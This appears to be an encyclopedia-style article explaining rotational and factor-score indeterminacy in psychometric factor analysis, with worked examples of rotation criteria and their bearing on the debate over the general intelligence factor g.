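# Factor indeterminacy and rotation in psychometric factor analysis

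## The common factor model and what test correlations determine

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that account for the correlations among many observed variables with a few unobserved ones, called factors. It was developed in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits, and is now also used in econometrics and epidemiology. The best-known factor is g, the general factor that psychologists posit to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

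Factors are not observed directly, and test correlations leave them undetermined in two ways. An analyst can replace a set of factors with certain weighted combinations of them without changing how well the model fits (rotational indeterminacy). Even when every number relating the factors to the tests is fixed, infinitely many different variables can meet the model's requirements for a factor (factor score indeterminacy). Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have argued since the late 1920s over what these indeterminacies mean for claims about traits such as intelligence.

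### Spearman's observation

Charles Spearman, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), compared children's school performance with their ability to tell apart nearly equal tones, shades and weights. The fullest data came from a preparatory school for boys. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, Spearman had ranks in four school subjects, a measure of pitch discrimination and a ranking of musical ability. Every correlation was positive:

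| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| English | | | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Maths | | | | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | | | | | .40 |

Spearman proposed that all branches of intellectual activity share one fundamental function "(or group of functions)", and that everything else in each activity is specific to that activity. He left the psychological nature of this function for later.

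Part of Spearman's evidence was the ratio of the average correlation between two groups of tests to the geometric mean of the average correlations within each group. If a single common element produces all the correlations, this ratio should be about 1. Over twelve pairs of groups, Spearman found an average of 1.00, with a mean deviation of .05. The ratio fell below 1 when the tests within a group closely resembled each other. Two Latin exercises correlated .66, two French ones .71, and the Latin with the French .59 on average, which gives .59/√(.66 × .71) = .86. Spearman concluded that each pair of exercises in the same language also had something of its own in common, so he already allowed an exception to the single factor for near-duplicate tests in 1904.

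### The model

Later writers generalised the proposal to any number of factors. In the common factor model, a person's score on a test is a weighted sum of that person's values on a few common factors, plus a remainder that belongs to the one test alone. The remainders of different tests do not correlate. Let x be the vector of scores on p tests, measured from their population means, f the vector of m factors and e the vector of remainders. Then

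x = Λf + e.

Λ is a p × m matrix whose entries, the loadings, are the weights with which each factor enters each test. A person's value on a factor is called a factor score. Since the scale of an unobserved variable is arbitrary, analysts usually give each factor a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The matrix Φ holds the correlations among the factors. Factors are orthogonal if the analyst requires them to be uncorrelated, which makes Φ the identity matrix, and oblique if they may correlate. The covariance matrix of the remainders, Ψ, is diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the unique variances, the part of each test's variance that no common factor explains.

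The covariance matrix of the tests, Σ, follows by multiplying out:

Σ = E[xxᵀ] = E[(Λf + e)(Λf + e)ᵀ]

= Λ E[ffᵀ] Λᵀ + Λ E[feᵀ] + E[efᵀ] Λᵀ + E[eeᵀ]

= ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ.

The two middle terms are zero because factors and remainders are uncorrelated in the model. Because Ψ is diagonal, it contributes nothing to the covariance between two different tests, so all of that covariance comes from the common factors.

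*Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis* (Anderson and Rubin, 1956) set out the model for mathematical statisticians. It calls the assumption of uncorrelated remainders crucial. It also points out that a test's unique variance combines measurement error with any real ability that only that test draws on. If each person takes each test once, the scores can't separate the two.

### Four tests and one factor

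*Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) gives an example with four tests and a single factor, with loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4. With standardised scores and one factor, the equation for Σ implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and that a test's unique variance is 1 minus its squared loading.

| Test | Loading | Variance due to the factor | Unique variance |
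|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | .64 | .36 |
| 2 | .6 | .36 | .64 |
| 3 | .5 | .25 | .75 |
| 4 | .4 | .16 | .84 |

The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is therefore .8 × .6 = .48. The other correlations are .40 (tests 1 and 3), .32 (1 and 4), .30 (2 and 3), .24 (2 and 4) and .20 (3 and 4).

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. For each, multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other:

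r₁₂r₃₄ = .48 × .20 = .096

r₁₃r₂₄ = .40 × .24 = .096

r₁₄r₂₃ = .32 × .30 = .096

The products agree because each is the product of all four loadings. The differences between them are called tetrad differences, and under a single common factor they are all zero. Correlations in general need not meet this condition. If tests 3 and 4 correlated .50, the first product would be .24 while the other two stayed at .096, and no choice of four loadings could reproduce the table.

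In 1904 Spearman used a looser form of the same idea, the "hierarchy". If each correlation is a product of two loadings, then ordering the tests from highest loading to lowest makes the correlations fall along every row and down every column. Spearman presented this corollary as a critical test of the theory. The boys' table fits the pattern, except that maths correlates .45 with pitch but .51 with music. The tetrad products, which are a stricter check, are close but not equal. They are .53, .52 and .47 for classics, French, English and maths, and .33, .38 and .41 for classics, French, pitch and music. With 22 boys, the usual formula gives a correlation of .57 a standard error of about .15, so gaps of this size are weak evidence for or against the theory.

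Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, writes that early factor analysts found it "almost magical" that they could test whether a small set of variables explaining all the correlations could exist, without ever observing those variables. Vanishing tetrads show that a single factor is a possible explanation, but not that it is the only one. Godfrey Thomson later produced the same pattern from many small causes with no general factor.

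Satisfying the tetrad conditions does not guarantee even that a one-factor model is possible. Anderson and Rubin prove that a covariance matrix fits a one-factor model if and only if the tetrad conditions hold and each test's implied common variance lies between zero and its total variance. Suppose test 1 correlates .8 with each of tests 2 and 3, which correlate .5 with each other. These correlations are possible, but one factor would have to account for .8 × .8/.5 = 1.28 of test 1's variance of 1, leaving a unique variance of −.28. Factor analysts call such impossible solutions Heywood cases.

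Large modern test batteries need more than one factor. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* reproduces a 2003 analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The analysis yielded a large general factor and nine narrower ones.

### Why a factor is not a principal component

People often confuse factor analysis with principal component analysis, which also reduces many tests to a few variables. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and the first one has the weights that account for as much of the tests' total variance as possible. Anyone with the scores can compute it. A common factor is meant to account for the correlations between the tests, which no weighted sum of their scores can do.

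To prove this, suppose the single factor in the example were a weighted sum of the tests, f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄. The model makes f uncorrelated with e₁. But only x₁ contains e₁, so the covariance of the weighted sum with e₁ is a₁ times the unique variance of test 1, or .36a₁. For that to be zero, a₁ must be zero, and the same argument shows that the other three weights must be zero. That would make f zero, so f cannot be a weighted sum of the tests. Johnson also explains this by counting dimensions. The factor and the four remainders are five mutually uncorrelated variables, but four tests span at most four dimensions.

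The first principal component of the example's correlation matrix correlates .81, .74, .67 and .58 with the tests, whereas the factor loadings are .8, .6, .5 and .4. The component accounts for about 50% of the total variance and the factor for about 35%. But when the part predicted by the component is subtracted from each test, what remains of tests 3 and 4 correlates about −.31. Subtracting the part predicted by the factor instead leaves a correlation of zero, as the model requires. So the factor explains the correlations and the component does not, but only the component can be computed from the tests, and this trade-off is the root of factor score indeterminacy.

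### Three questions about the population

Suppose the model is true and someone knows Σ exactly. Steiger distinguishes three things that might still be open, each arising only once the one before it is settled:

1. Does Σ fix the unique variances, Ψ?
2. If so, does it fix the loadings, Λ?
3. If it fixes both, does it fix the factor scores?

Steiger complains that textbooks generally omit at least one of the three questions or describe it obscurely. Because factors can be rotated, the answer to the second question is no whenever there are two or more factors, unless the analyst adds assumptions. The answer to the third question is no even with a single factor and known loadings.

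A larger sample would not settle any of these questions. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, made this point for statistical models in general. Data can at best reveal the exact distribution of the observed variables. If two different sets of hidden quantities generate the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every hidden structure that the model allows and that generates the observed distribution. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give a short proof. If two parameter values imply the same distribution of the data at every sample size, then any estimator has the same distribution under both, so it cannot converge to the correct value in both cases. Testing a million people instead of a hundred gives a far more accurate estimate of Σ, but it cannot determine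 anything that the exact Σ would leave undetermined.

### Whether the correlations fix the unique variances

The first question gets the least attention, perhaps because the answer is yes for most test batteries used in practice. But the answer can be no, as the smallest case shows.

If only tests 1 and 2 from the example are analyzed, their correlation of .48 does not determine their loadings. Loadings of .8 and .6 reproduce it, and so do .96 and .5, or any other pair whose product is .48. The first loading can lie anywhere between .48 and 1, so the unique variance of test 1 can lie anywhere between 0 and about .77. Adding the assumption that the two loadings are equal would fix both at about .69. But Koopmans and Reiersol hold that a model should rest on prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps on simplicity, and never on the wish to make some interesting quantity identifiable.

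A third test removes the problem. The squared loading of test 1 is now

λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ = (.48 × .40)/.30 = .64,

and its unique variance is .36, with no freedom left. With the fourth test there are two more routes to the same number, r₁₂r₁₄/r₂₄ and r₁₃r₁₄/r₃₄, and both also give .64. The agreement between the routes is the tetrad condition over again. Three tests are just enough to compute the unique variances, and from the fourth on there is something left over to test the model with. Anderson and Rubin prove that for one factor the unique variances are identified exactly when at least three loadings differ from zero.

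A two-factor model needs more than four tests to identify the unique variances. Suppose test 1 correlates .36 with each of three others, which correlate .66 (tests 2 and 3), .60 (2 and 4) and .56 (3 and 4) among themselves. The tetrad differences do not vanish, so one factor cannot reproduce these correlations, but two orthogonal factors can. In one solution, all four tests load .6 on the first factor, and tests 2, 3 and 4 load .6, .5 and .4 on the second. The unique variances are then .64, .28, .39 and .48. In another solution, test 1 loads .8 on the first factor and the other tests load .45, while tests 2, 3 and 4 load roughly .71, .64 and .56 on the second. This gives the same correlations, but the unique variances are about .36, .29, .39 and .49. The correlations therefore do not determine whether most of test 1's variance is unique or common. Anderson and Rubin show that with four tests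 and two factors the unique variances are never identified.

Counting equations explains the pattern. Σ supplies p(p + 1)/2 distinct numbers. The unknowns are p unique variances and pm loadings, less m(m − 1)/2 for the freedom to rotate. Equations minus unknowns come to

½[(p − m)² − (p + m)].

This gives the rule of thumb, quoted by Steiger, that the unique variances are almost certainly identified if (p − m)² is greater than p + m. Solving for m gives the Ledermann bound, an upper limit on the number of factors for a given number of tests. The bound is 3 for six tests, 6 for ten and 10 for fifteen.

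| Tests | Factors | (p − m)² | p + m | Unique variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Never identified |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Identified if all loadings are nonzero |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | Identified if at least three loadings are nonzero |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Never identified |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 7 | Identified for almost all loadings |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | Two solutions in general |

Counting equations cannot by itself prove that Σ determines Ψ, since some of the equations may be redundant. Anderson and Rubin gave a sufficient condition. Σ determines Ψ if, whichever row of Λ (that is, whichever test) is deleted, the remaining rows contain two separate sets of m rows, each of rank m. Rank m means that no factor's loadings within the set are a linear combination of the other factors' loadings. The proof extends the calculation for three tests. The common part of Σ has rank m, so every square block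 of m + 1 rows and columns within it has determinant zero. Under the condition, one can choose a block for each test in which that test's common variance is the only unknown, and then solve for it. The condition requires at least 2m + 1 tests, which is often more than the rule of thumb requires. With six factors, for example, it requires thirteen tests rather than eleven.

For a long time nobody had proved the rule of thumb. Bekker and ten Berge (1997), in *Generic Global Identification in Factor Analysis*, proved it for "almost all" parameter values, meaning that below the Ledermann bound, the loadings and unique variances for which identification fails form a set of zero volume. For six tests and three factors, which is exactly at the bound, there are in general two solutions, and Bekker and ten Berge give a formula for the second. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Matching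 Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, still list models at the bound as the open cases when the loadings are otherwise unrestricted.

"Almost all" is weaker than it sounds, because the exceptions include loading patterns that psychologists have reason to expect. Four tests and one factor pass the rule of thumb easily, 9 against 5, but if two of the four loadings are zero, only one nonzero correlation remains, as in the two-test case. Five tests and two factors pass by 9 to 7, but if only two of the tests load on the second factor, their unique variances are not identified. As Sturma and colleagues note, a result for unrestricted loadings does not carry over to models with many zeros, where each factor needs at least three tests, whether or not it shares them with other factors. Anderson and Rubin's condition has no such exceptions, because it applies to the particular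 loadings at hand.

When a battery has many tests for each factor, Σ determines the unique variances. Subtracting them from Σ leaves ΛΦΛᵀ, the part of Σ that the common factors produce. With one factor, ΛΦΛᵀ determines the loadings, except that all their signs can be reversed. With two or more factors, infinitely many loading matrices give the same ΛΦΛᵀ.

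## How rotation gives several sets of factors for the same correlations

To see where the other loading matrices come from, take any m × m matrix T that has an inverse, and insert T and T⁻¹ between the loadings and the factors:

Λf = ΛTT⁻¹f = (ΛT)(T⁻¹f).

ΛT is a new loading matrix, and T⁻¹f is a new set of factors, each a weighted combination of the old ones. Each person's scores still split into the same common part and the same remainder. The new factors have the covariance matrix T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)ᵀ, and in the formula for Σ every T cancels:

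(ΛT) [T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)ᵀ] (ΛT)ᵀ = ΛΦΛᵀ.

Factor analysts call this replacement a rotation because an orthogonal T turns the factor axes without changing the angles between them (T may also reverse an axis). They use the same word for oblique factors, even though the axes of oblique factors can each turn by a different amount.

### Six tests and several sets of factors

Suppose that three verbal tests and three spatial tests correlate .58 within each group and .42 between groups. The following three sets of factors fit these correlations equally well, all with a unique variance of .42 for every test.

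| | Two abilities: verbal | Two abilities: spatial | General factor | Contrast | Correlated abilities: verbal | Correlated abilities: spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1–3 | .7 | .3 | .707 | .283 | .762 | 0 |
| Tests 4–6 | .3 | .7 | .707 | −.283 | 0 | .762 |

The two abilities in the first pair of columns are uncorrelated, as are the general factor and the contrast. The abilities in the last pair correlate .724. The arithmetic is short:

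| | Within a group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two abilities | .7² + .3² = .58 | 2 × .7 × .3 = .42 |
| General factor and contrast | .707² + .283² = .58 | .707² − .283² = .42 |
| Correlated abilities | .762² = .58 | .762² × .724 = .42 |

The three accounts give quite different psychological explanations. With two uncorrelated abilities, every test draws on both, though more on one. With a general factor, one variable helps on all six tests, and a second variable, a contrast, raises verbal scores while lowering spatial ones. With correlated abilities, each test draws on a single ability, and people who have more of one ability tend to have more of the other.

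The three accounts also predict the same test scores for each person. For example, someone may be one standard deviation above average on the uncorrelated verbal ability and average on the uncorrelated spatial one. The general factor is the sum of these two abilities divided by √2, and the contrast is their difference divided by √2, so this person scores .707 on both. On the correlated verbal and spatial abilities, the same person scores .919 and .394. The predicted verbal test score is .7 × 1 in the first account, .707 × .707 + .283 × .707 in the second and .762 × .919 in the third, all of which equal .7.

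Other rotations give less symmetrical solutions. In one with uncorrelated factors, the verbal tests load .762 on the first factor and zero on the second, while the spatial tests load .551 on the first and .525 on the second. An analyst who saw only this solution might conclude that spatial tests require everything that verbal tests do, plus something extra. Swapping the two groups' loadings gives a solution that fits equally well but suggests the opposite conclusion.

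### How many restrictions remove the freedom

T has m² entries. If the factors must remain uncorrelated with variance 1, T must satisfy TTᵀ = I, which gives m(m + 1)/2 separate equations. That leaves m² − m(m + 1)/2 = m(m − 1)/2 quantities free, and the analyst needs that many restrictions to fix the rotation. If the factors may correlate and only their variances must equal 1, there are m equations and m² − m free quantities. With two factors, one quantity is free in the orthogonal case and two in the oblique case, because orthogonal axes turn together through one angle while each oblique axis has its own angle. With seven factors, the counts are 21 and 42.

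Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, also puts the minimum number of restrictions at m² − m and gives examples of how to reach it. An analyst can fix m² − m loadings in advance, usually at zero. Alternatively, the analyst can get half of the restrictions by requiring uncorrelated factors and the other half by requiring ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ to be diagonal. In the six-test example, this second method gives the general factor and the contrast, but that is not evidence for a general factor, because the method is a mathematical convention. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, call constraints of this sort "arbitrary but mathematically convenient" and use them only to get a starting point for rotation.

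The order and signs of the factors are arbitrary whatever the analyst does, but this is harmless. Reversing a factor called "verbal ability" only turns it into "lack of verbal ability".

### Thurstone's simple structure

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, extended factor analysis to several factors in the 1930s and proposed choosing the rotation by the pattern of zeros among the loadings. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists the five rules from Thurstone's 1947 textbook. For m factors they are:

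1. Each test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor has zero loadings from at least m tests.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests load on one of them and have a zero loading on the other.
4. If there are four or more factors, several tests load on neither factor of any given pair.
5. For every pair of factors, only a few tests load on both.

Of the solutions in the first table above, only the correlated abilities meet these rules. The two uncorrelated abilities have no zero loadings, and neither do the general factor and the contrast. Rule 2 excludes any general factor on which every test loads. So an analyst who rotates to simple structure and then reports finding no general factor has learned nothing about g, because the rules had already excluded it at this level.

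The rules are stricter than mathematically necessary. Subject to some conditions on rank, m − 1 zeros per factor are enough to determine an oblique rotation. According to Browne, the psychologist Allen Yates pointed out that Thurstone originally meant the first rule to define simple structure and the others to make the solution stable.

Gorsuch explains in *Basic Factor Models* that Thurstone hoped simple structure would let a test keep the same loadings when it moved to another battery with the same common factors. Gorsuch nevertheless calls the choice of simple structure "mathematically arbitrary". Steiger suspects that the spread of computer rotation made people forget to ask why one would expect simple structure in many systems of variables. It is a reasonable expectation if the mind has separate abilities and the test designer has included tests that use only some of them. If every mental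 test draws on every ability, rotating to simple structure will produce the wrong factors.

Thurstone knew the true factors in one case. He took the height, length and width of thirty imaginary boxes and computed 26 measurements from them, such as height times length, or length divided by width. He correlated the measurements, extracted three factors and rotated them by hand until they matched the three dimensions. Only three of the 26 measurements depend on a single dimension, so most load on two or more factors. The box problem has been a standard test for rotation methods ever since.

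### Varimax and quartimax

Rotation by hand could take weeks or even months, and the analyst's knowledge of the tests influenced each step. Thurstone (1954), in *An analytical method for simple structure*, wrote of having tried many times to replace the graphical work with a formula. Around the same time, Browne recounts, four authors with different rationales independently arrived at what is now called quartimax. It maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings:

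Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴,

where i runs over the tests and j over the factors. In an orthogonal rotation each test's squared loadings have a fixed sum, so the sum of fourth powers is largest when each test has one large loading and otherwise small ones.

Henry Kaiser's varimax, published in 1958, looks down the columns instead. For each factor it takes the variance of the squared loadings across the p tests, and it maximises the total:

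V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ].

In the example, each of the two uncorrelated ability factors has three squared loadings of .49 and three of .09. Their mean is .29 and each differs from it by .20, so their variance is .04. The six squared loadings are all .50 on the general factor and all .08 on the contrast, so their variance is zero on both factors.

| | Two abilities | General factor and contrast |
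|---|---|---|
| Varimax | .04 + .04 = .08 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Quartimax | 6 × (.7⁴ + .3⁴) = 1.489 | 6 × (.707⁴ + .283⁴) = 1.538 |

Varimax therefore gives the two abilities, and quartimax gives the general factor. Each solution scores at least as high on its own criterion as any other orthogonal rotation. The same correlations lead to opposite conclusions about whether there is a general factor, depending on which criterion the analyst selects.

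Varimax gives two uncorrelated factors for two groups like these, however closely the groups correlate. If tests in different groups correlated .57 instead of .42, almost as much as tests in the same group, the loadings would be about .59 and .49. Varimax still wouldn't produce a general factor with equal loadings, because such a factor always scores zero on the varimax criterion. Browne notes that analysts adopted varimax because it was less prone than quartimax to produce a general factor, and that in 1999 it was still the most common orthogonal rotation in leading psychology journals. We can therefore learn little about the tests from the absence of a general factor in a varimax solution.

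Quartimax does not always give a general factor either. In the example it gives one only when the correlation between groups is more than about .71 times the correlation within them, and here the ratio is .724. If the smaller loadings were .28 instead of .3, the correlations would be about .57 within groups and .39 between them, and quartimax would give the two abilities instead (with a criterion value of 1.477, against 1.430 for the general factor solution). In a real sample, chance could easily shift the correlations that much.

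Varimax and quartimax both belong to a family called orthomax, whose members differ in how much they penalise unequal columns. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem by Bernaards and Jennrich that if some orthogonal rotation gives every test a nonzero loading on at most one factor, that rotation maximises all the usual orthomax criteria. Fukasaku and colleagues add that such a rotation exists only if the tests form clusters whose rows of loadings are parallel within a cluster and perpendicular between clusters. Tests in different clusters would then be uncorrelated. Mental tests nearly always correlate positively, so the theorem does not guarantee that the criteria agree for them.

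### Oblique criteria

Thurstone preferred oblique factors, since it seemed unlikely that real abilities would be exactly uncorrelated. Early computer methods for oblique rotation often failed because the factors drifted together until they correlated 1. Jennrich and Sampson solved this in 1966 with direct quartimin, which minimises the products of squared loadings within each test:

Σᵢ Σⱼ<ₖ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₖ².

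This comes to .265 for the two uncorrelated abilities, .240 for the general factor and contrast, and 0 for the correlated abilities. Direct quartimin therefore selects the correlated abilities. Direct quartimin is a special case of direct oblimin, which adds a parameter that controls how far the factors may correlate. According to *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025), setting the parameter to zero gives quartimin, increasingly negative values make the factors less correlated, and positive values can produce degenerate solutions.

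Promax starts from an orthogonal solution, usually varimax, and creates a target by raising the loadings to some power so that small ones shrink towards zero. It then looks for the oblique rotation closest to that target. Browne complains that users have to choose the power anew each time and that the choice noticeably affects the result. In the six-test example, a power of 2 gives loadings of .69 and .13 and a correlation of .50 between the factors. A power of 4 gives loadings of .74 and .03 and a correlation of .69.

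Yates's geomin is closer to Thurstone's first rule. For each test, it takes the geometric mean of the squared loadings, which is zero if any loading is zero. A test with loadings of .6, .6 and 0 adds nothing to geomin but adds .36 × .36 = .13 to quartimin, to which a test adds nothing only if it loads on a single factor. Geomin therefore tolerates complex tests better. But once one of a test's loadings is zero, the others don't affect what it adds to geomin, so Browne adds a small constant to each squared loading to make the solution less arbitrary.

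Liu and colleagues propose minimising the sum of |λᵢⱼ|ᵖ, with the exponent p between 0 and 1. Smooth criteria such as quartimin and geomin barely distinguish a loading of zero from one of .02, so they tend to return many small loadings where the true ones are zero, even if the unrotated loadings contain no error. The new criteria penalise small departures from zero more sharply. An exponent below 1 recovers some patterns that an exponent of 1 misses, but makes the minimum harder to find, so Liu and colleagues recommend starting with 1. For the six tests with oblique factors, an exponent of 1 again gives the correlated abilities. With orthogonal factors, it gives one of the lopsided solutions described above, where one group of tests loads on a single factor and the other group on both, so three reasonable criteria for orthogonal rotation give three different solutions for the same correlations.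 The sum for the lopsided solution is 5.51, compared with 5.94 for the general factor and contrast and 6.00 for the two abilities.

### Local optima and the box problem

Computers usually search for the best rotation by improving a starting position step by step, so they can end at a local optimum, which is better than all nearby rotations but not the best overall. Browne tested for this by running many rotations from random starting positions, first on a classic battery of 24 psychological tests taken by 145 people. Nearly all the rotation criteria gave similar and sensible results for this battery, because about two thirds of the tests each load mainly on one factor.

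The box problem was much harder. Browne started each criterion from 100 random positions and checked how often it recovered the three dimensions:

| Criterion | Factors | Different optima found | Starts that recovered the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | Orthogonal | 1 | 0% |
| Varimax | Orthogonal | 1 | 0% |
| Infomax | Orthogonal | 3 | 15% |
| Geomin | Orthogonal | 4 | 27% |
| Minimum entropy | Orthogonal | 2 | 56% |
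| Direct quartimin | Oblique | 1 | 0% |
| Infomax | Oblique | 6 | 12% |
| Geomin | Oblique | 4 | 16% |

Infomax and minimum entropy are criteria based on measures from information theory. Each criterion that gave the same solution every time gave a wrong one. Each of the others had several optima, one of them correct, but the correct optimum scored best only for oblique geomin. Browne concludes that nobody could have identified the correct solution without knowing how Thurstone had made the data.

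Cureton and Mulaik's weighting scheme gives more weight, before rotation, to tests that seem to measure a single factor. With this weighting, every criterion in the table recovered the dimensions. Browne then constructed twelve tests on which the scheme fails. Ten of them load on only one factor, and the other two load .10 on each of two factors. The scheme gives the ten single-factor tests a weight of zero, so the other two determine the rotation. As a result, tests that should load .90 on one factor load .52 on all three.

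Later work suggests that finding the optimum is now the smaller problem, at least for varimax and its relatives. Weide and Beauducel (2019), in *Varimax Rotation Based on Gradient Projection Is a Feasible Alternative to SPSS*, compared two varimax programs on simulated data, some of it designed to have a second, local optimum. The programs gave the same results in most conditions. *BOOOM* (2026) introduces a general-purpose optimiser that did about as well as MATLAB's varimax routine on problems ranging from 30 tests and 5 factors to 200 tests and 30 factors.

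Fukasaku and colleagues used computer algebra instead of step-by-step search to find every stationary point of four orthomax criteria. A stationary point is a rotation at which a small turn leaves the criterion unchanged to first order. They simulated nine tests and three factors, starting with loadings in perfect uncorrelated clusters and replacing more and more of this order with noise. Most cases had only one maximum, and a standard program came close to it. However, some other stationary points had more loadings near zero than the maximum did. Quartimax also produced simpler loadings than varimax, which surprised the researchers because varimax is much more popular. That comparison may not apply to ability tests, since the simulated clusters were uncorrelated to begin with.

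Geomin still needs many random starts. *Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation* reports multiple solutions in various simulated situations and finds that 100 random starts appear sufficient to reveal them. It also finds that the best rotation in the population may be only a local optimum in a sample. Choosing the best-scoring solution can then mean missing the right one, as in Browne's trials.

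Real test batteries can be just as ambiguous. Browne extracted eight factors from 16 tests of the Woodcock–Johnson battery, taken by 763 people, and two very different oblique criteria gave nearly the same loadings. Browne then analysed these 16 tests together with 17 others, using correlations based on at most 294 people each. Memory for Names, one of the 16, had loaded almost entirely on long-term retrieval in the first analysis. In the second, it loaded .42 on fluid reasoning and .24 on retrieval with an oblique relative of varimax, but .73 and .07 with geomin. The smaller sample and the extra tests may explain why the results changed from the first analysis, but not the difference between .42 and .73, because both figures come from the same correlations.

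*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index from 0 to 1 for comparing rotations. The index is the geometric mean of the proportion of variance that the common factors explain and a measure of how concentrated each factor's loadings are. Rotation does not change the variance explained, so only concentration affects how rotations of the same solution compare on the index. For the six tests, with the recommended settings, the index is .51 for the correlated abilities, .39 for the uncorrelated ones, and 0 for the general factor and contrast. Like varimax, the index is biased against a general factor with equal loadings, so it measures interpretability only for someone who already thinks that a good factor involves few tests.

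*FactorFlow* (Tuazon, Olea and Juayong, 2026) describes how analysts try several rotations and keep the one that makes the most sense to them. The software displays two solutions side by side and has a large language model write an interpretation of the loadings. Testers found it easy to use, but a usability survey cannot show whether the rotation they chose was correct. A plausible interpretation is weak evidence for one set of factors when every other set for the six tests has a plausible interpretation too.

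### Whether g survives rotation

The dispute over g was partly about rotation. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, showed that Spearman's single general factor was not enough, but kept it and added narrower ones. Thurstone rotated to simple structure and in 1938 proposed seven primary mental abilities with no general factor above them. In the six-test example, Burt's kind of solution is the general factor with its contrast and Thurstone's early kind is the two uncorrelated abilities, and the correlations give no basis for choosing between them.

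The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used rotation to argue against g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that g appears when the analyst runs the first axis through the middle of all the tests, and disappears when the analyst moves the axes to Thurstone's positions, although the data are the same. He reasoned that if an equally legitimate choice of axes removes g, factor analysis gives no grounds for believing that g is a real thing in people's heads.

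Gould was right that the two solutions are equivalent, but the correlation of .42 between verbal and spatial tests remains when the general factor is removed. In the solution with two uncorrelated abilities, the correlation arises because each ability also affects the other group's tests, with loadings of .3. Removing those loadings to reach true simple structure makes the abilities correlate .724. No rotation gives abilities that are both uncorrelated and confined to their own tests. Thurstone came to accept correlated factors.

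Arthur Jensen and John Carroll, two psychologists who defended g, replied to Gould that if the primary abilities correlate, one can factor-analyse their correlations in turn, and a general factor reappears one level up, called a second-order factor. For example, in one of Browne's oblique solutions for the 24 psychological tests, the four factors correlate between .41 and .52. A single second-order factor with loadings of .69, .71, .60 and .75 reproduces all six correlations to within about .02. It would account for between a third and just over half of the variance of each primary factor.

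The reply succeeds against the claim that rotation makes g vanish without trace. It does not show how strong g is, because the correlations among the primary factors depend on the oblique rotation. A lone second-order factor cannot itself be rotated, but it inherits the freedom of the level below. For the six tests, if g has the same influence on both abilities, its share of the common variance is:

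| Rotation | Correlation between the abilities | Share of common variance due to g |
|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated abilities | 0 | 0% |
| Promax, power 2 | .50 | 57% |
| Promax, power 4 | .69 | 70% |
| Direct quartimin | .72 | 72% |
| General factor and contrast | – | 86% |

The assumption of equal influence is needed because, as with two tests, one correlation is not enough to determine two loadings. In the direct quartimin solution, the two lopsided extremes would make g identical with either verbal ability or spatial ability. Browne's four primary factors avoid this problem, and their correlations could also have been inconsistent with a single second-order factor.

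A second-order factor that passes this test is not necessarily a single cause, and neither is a factor that satisfies Spearman's tetrads. The test also takes the primary factors as given, so Jensen and Carroll still have to justify preferring one oblique rotation to the others, which they cannot do from the correlations.

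## When the data single out one rotation

Correlations are only part of the information in a set of test scores. The scores also show, for example, how many people are far from the average, and whether people who are extreme on one test tend to be extreme on others. Anderson and Rubin state that rotated models are indistinguishable if the factors are normally distributed or the analyst uses only variances and covariances. This leaves two ways to fix the rotation. An analyst can assume that the factors are independent and not normal and use the whole distribution of the scores, or use only the correlations and assume that some loadings are zero.

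### Normal and non-normal factors

Two independent normal factors with variance 1 have the joint density

(1/2π) exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2).

The joint density of two independent standard normal factors depends only on f₁² + f₂², the squared distance from the origin, which no rotation changes. The rotated factors are therefore also independent and normal. The loadings Λ and ΛT imply exactly the same distribution of test scores, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish between them.

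The normal distribution is the only one for which rotation leaves the joint density of two independent, identically distributed variables unchanged. This is Maxwell's theorem, which James Clerk Maxwell used in 1860 in work on the motion of gas molecules. Suppose two independent variables have the same smooth density g, so that their joint density is g(f₁)g(f₂). If rotation leaves the joint density unchanged, it depends only on f₁² + f₂². Then log g(f₁) + log g(f₂) also depends only on f₁² + f₂², which is possible only if log g(f) is a constant plus a multiple of f², so g is a normal density.

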